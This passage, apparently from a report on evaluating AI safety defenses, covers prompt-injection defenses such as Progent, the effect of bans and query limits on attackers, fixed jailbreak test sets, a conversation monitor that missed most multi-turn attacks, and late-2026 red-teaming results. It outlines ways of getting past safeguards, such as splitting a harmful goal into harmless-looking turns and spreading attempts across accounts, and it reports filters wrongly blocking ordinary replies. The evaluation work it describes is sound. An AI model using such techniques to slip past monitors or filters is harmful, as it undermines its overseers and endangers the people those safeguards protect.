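The filter blocks 0.4% of 50,000 ordinary replies, which is within the limit the company claimed. At 10 million replies a day, that rate would still wrongly block 40,000. The company could make the filter stricter to stop the purpose-built attack, but it would then have to measure false refusals again, because the attack results and the false refusal rate describe the same defense only if they come from the same settings.

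A defense can worsen the answers to harmless requests without refusing them, and a count of refusals would miss this. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. The older model's answers to those requests may be worse.

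### A first run on a defense outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues wrote a protocol of this kind for "out-of-band" defenses against prompt injection. In these defenses, program code outside the model decides which actions an assistant may take, whatever the model has read. Narisetty and colleagues compare them with the solution to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers stopped it by setting the structure of each command before adding the user's text, rather than getting better at spotting malicious text. But the designers of out-of-band defenses have tested them mostly on fixed attacks, as did the designers of many defenses that were later broken.

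The protocol calls for an attacker that knows the defense's rules and tries several methods: optimizing the injected text, disguising its source, persuading the user to approve a harmful action, and looking for indirect leaks of information. It measures attack success, the assistant's usefulness, how often the assistant asks for approval, and the added computation.

The first run was much narrower and tested only one defense, Progent, which checks each of the assistant's actions against a list of permissions. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during a task. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack template targeting that model. The assistant was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, working in three of AgentDojo's simulated applications.

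| Application | Attack success, no defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | User tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

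Progent stopped most of the standard attacks, but the adaptive result is weak evidence because the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, and adapting should never lower an attacker's success. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that rewording the injection to influence the model that writes the permissions also made the assistant less likely to follow the injection. If we count a case as broken when either attack works, the average success rate must be between about 5% and 7%, higher than for either attack alone.

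The attack was also adaptive only in that its designers tailored it to Progent. It did not change in response to what the assistant did. Ma and colleagues' test complements this one because their attacker did learn from results, and it made no progress against Progent either. Neither test included an attack that reaches its goal using only actions Progent permits, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next experiment.

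The Workspace results can't show whether Progent works, because no attack succeeded there even without it. In one example the researchers examined, the assistant had read the injection and ignored it. They repeated the whole experiment three times, and the average for the adaptive attack varied by only 0.04 percentage points. The measurement is therefore repeatable, but running the same template on the same tasks doesn't show how well a different attack would do.

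With Progent, the assistant completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks as before, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on out-of-band enforcement, but they describe their result as a preliminary data point.

### When the defender reacts

So far the defense has stayed still while the attacker searched. A real provider also limits queries, bans accounts and patches weaknesses, and each of these changes the attacker's problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and gets the account banned with probability $b$. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

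$$\frac{p}{p+b}$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success ($p$) and a 2% chance of triggering a ban ($b$), an attacker with one account has a 20% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, they would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. With ten accounts that the provider can't link, their chance of success rises to 89%. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account.

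A test of a whole product should include bans and query limits if the attacker has to search on that product. A test of only the model or a filter should leave them out. If a provider bans the tester after 50 queries, the measured success rate stops rising at that point, and the tester could mistake an effective ban for a robust model. Someone who learns of a working attack from another person may need only one query, so a ban would come too late. Reporting results with and without bans and query limits would show how much of the protection depends on stopping the attacker during the search.

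Attackers can also spread their attempts across several companies' models, so each company sees only some of the failures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which people refused by one company's model try others until they give up, attract attention or find one weak enough to comply.

Bans are even less effective against indirect prompt injections, because the attacker may have no account with the provider. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the injection works on 0.5% of the assistants that read it, about five users are harmed, and the provider has no reason to ban any of them.

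Some defenses change with the user's history. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that it can be made to refuse more readily for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI has also improved how its safeguards use context from earlier conversations, which makes it harder for an attacker to start over after a failed attempt. A tester therefore has to record whether an account was new, trusted or already under suspicion, because the same message may get a different reply depending on the account.

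Defenses change as developers patch them. After the jailbreak that led to the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 69 tries for an even chance of success. If the classifier instead always missed certain versions of the attack, the attacker would need to find only one of them. A good test of a patch therefore starts a new search from the old attack, as a fuzzer would from a seed, and measures how much effort the next success takes.

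### Cost, comparison and misuse

A full evaluation is expensive, and few academic groups can pay for both experts and large automated searches. But a tester can run the cheapest attacks first and stop if the defense fails. If attacks chosen at random already succeed on 30% of requests, the tester doesn't need a planning agent to reject a claimed success rate of 5%. A group that can't afford strong attackers can still publish a narrower claim, such as one about static attacks only.

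Adaptive searches are also hard to repeat because attacking models' outputs vary randomly, human attackers use different methods, and a commercial target may change between tests. Several runs will show how much the results vary. A successful attack is much easier to check than to find, because another researcher can replay the saved conversation against the same version of the target, even if a second search would have missed the attack.

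Attacks built for different defenses do not give comparable scores. If one defense fails 10% of the time and another 20%, the second may have faced a better attack. A leaderboard for language models could follow RobustBench and list two figures for each model. The result from a standard set of attacks would be used to compare models, and the worst known result would be used to test the developer's claim.

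Once an attacker becomes standard, developers have a reason to train their models against it, and scores may then improve faster than security. Training on attacks is still useful, as the results for the RETA defense suggest. Evaluators can address this problem by keeping some attackers out of development and replacing them regularly. A new attacker gives better evidence if none of its attacks were in the training data.

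Publishing working attacks could help people misuse the model, but withholding them makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the attack was. A reasonable compromise is to publish a general description of the search method, the budgets and the success curves, and give the working inputs only to the developer and a few vetted evaluators. Most readers then have to rely on those evaluators, but they can at least check the reported figures against the logs.

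### What fixed test sets are good for

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and repeat, and it is enough to reject a bad defense, because an attacker can copy attacks that are already public. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) used such a set to audit six defenses that act on the user's input. It tested five of them against 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were fluent text, such as role-play, and were not tuned against the defenses. Without a defense, they worked on only two of the models, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

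| Defense | What it does to a prompt | ASR on Phi-4 | ASR on Granite 4.1 | Average for six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a vote | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | Removes text from the end and filters each shortened version | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides some words, has a model fill them in, and takes a vote | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
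| Semantic smoothing | Rephrases seven copies and takes a vote | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks statistically unusual text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

None of these defenses gave consistent protection, even without an adaptive attacker. Before the test, Pratap and colleagues recorded the assumption behind each defense and predicted how it would fail. SmoothLLM, for example, assumes that changing a few characters will ruin an attack, which is true of GCG's strings of odd tokens but not of a role-play scenario. The perplexity filter's detector flagged no prompts in 3,000 records because the attacks read like ordinary text.

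Pratap and colleagues also report that 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense had a higher ASR than the same model without a defense. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. In seven of the 11, the model's ASR was 0% without a defense, so it could not fall. Five of the 11 involved erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, which can block a prompt but can't make a model more willing to answer it, so those increases probably came from chance or differences in procedure. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% for SmoothLLM on Phi-4, is statistically significant by itself, but the researchers did not correct for making 30 comparisons. The fall on Granite from 56% to 28% is much less likely to be due to chance.

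The sixth defense monitors whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 conversations that split a harmful goal into four innocent-looking turns. The monitor missed 88% of the 2,526 attacks that succeeded. It also flagged 15% of the unsuccessful conversations. The researchers count these flags as false alarms, but the unsuccessful conversations appear to have been attempted attacks too, so flagging them could be correct. The published design does not specify how the monitor should combine evidence from different turns, so the result applies to the rule that Pratap and colleagues chose.

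They recommend a four-step audit before anyone relies on such a defense:

1. Write down the assumption that the defense depends on.
2. Do the arithmetic. A unanimous vote among five copies, for example, is too few to show with 95% confidence that most altered copies would get the same result, while six are enough.
3. Look for harm as well as protection.
4. Include at least one attack that uses a conversation. DeepSeek-R1 had resisted all 100 single prompts, but 76% of the conversations succeeded against it even with the monitor running.

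The audit is a minimum test, and passing it would not show how a defense handles an adaptive attacker. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a similar minimum for whole products.

Fixed sets also suit regression testing, which checks that old faults have not returned. Retraining a model for one purpose can undo a fix made for another, and replaying old attacks is a quick way to detect this. OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing against GPT-6 Astra, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The two tests measure different things, since a model can resist every old jailbreak and still be vulnerable to new ones.

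### What developers reported in late 2026

Anthropic's testing of Claude Fable 5.1 follows much of the protocol. Its automated attacker, rewind-attacker, is a language model without the usual refusals, told to behave like a human tester. It can call the target up to 400 times, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal in a sealed-off computer system, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it, so success does not depend on how convincing a reply looks. After eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

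The outside testers included a human team from Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software vulnerabilities. The team found no universal jailbreak and no task in which Fable 5.1 alone produced a working attack from start to finish. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. A control test using only the weaker model would check this, which matters because real attackers can also combine models.

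Gray Swan, a security company, also ran its own automated attacker, Shade, on 100 clearly harmful questions and 100 that could have a legitimate purpose. Shade got useful information for none of the clearly harmful questions and two of the others. By the rule of three, zero successes on 100 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% for the same attacker on similar questions.

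For prompt injection, Anthropic reports results on a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from its public competitions because they worked on many models. Fable 5.1 did better than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to those models make them look worse than the others. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models face only attacks that people developed on other models. An attacker working directly on Fable 5.1 might succeed considerably more often.

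OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate per request doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed after 10 or 100 attempts.

Kurakin and colleagues' results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at two query budgets show the effect of persistence more directly, but only for the model without its usual safeguards.

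One of the two kinds of evidence in Gray Swan's tracker comes from private benchmarks, which measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds against each model. On chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On biological weapons, it was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't account for an attacker who keeps trying.

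The other kind of evidence comes from the Arena, Gray Swan's series of public contests, in which people adapt freely. A month-long contest in 2025 drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). That success rate of about 3.4% averages beginners with experts. In a later set of Arena figures, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model. The Arena also counts each message as an attempt, so the rate is lower when successes take more messages.

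A falling rate of successful attacks in red-teaming contests may not mean that models have become safer. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that skilled participants in the first Arena in 2024 could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said that models have become substantially more robust since then. But he also said that attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for a prompt-injection contest in October 2026 and added training for beginners. The contest's rules require a person to direct any AI agent a contestant uses, so the results measure what people can do with such tools, not what an agent could do alone.
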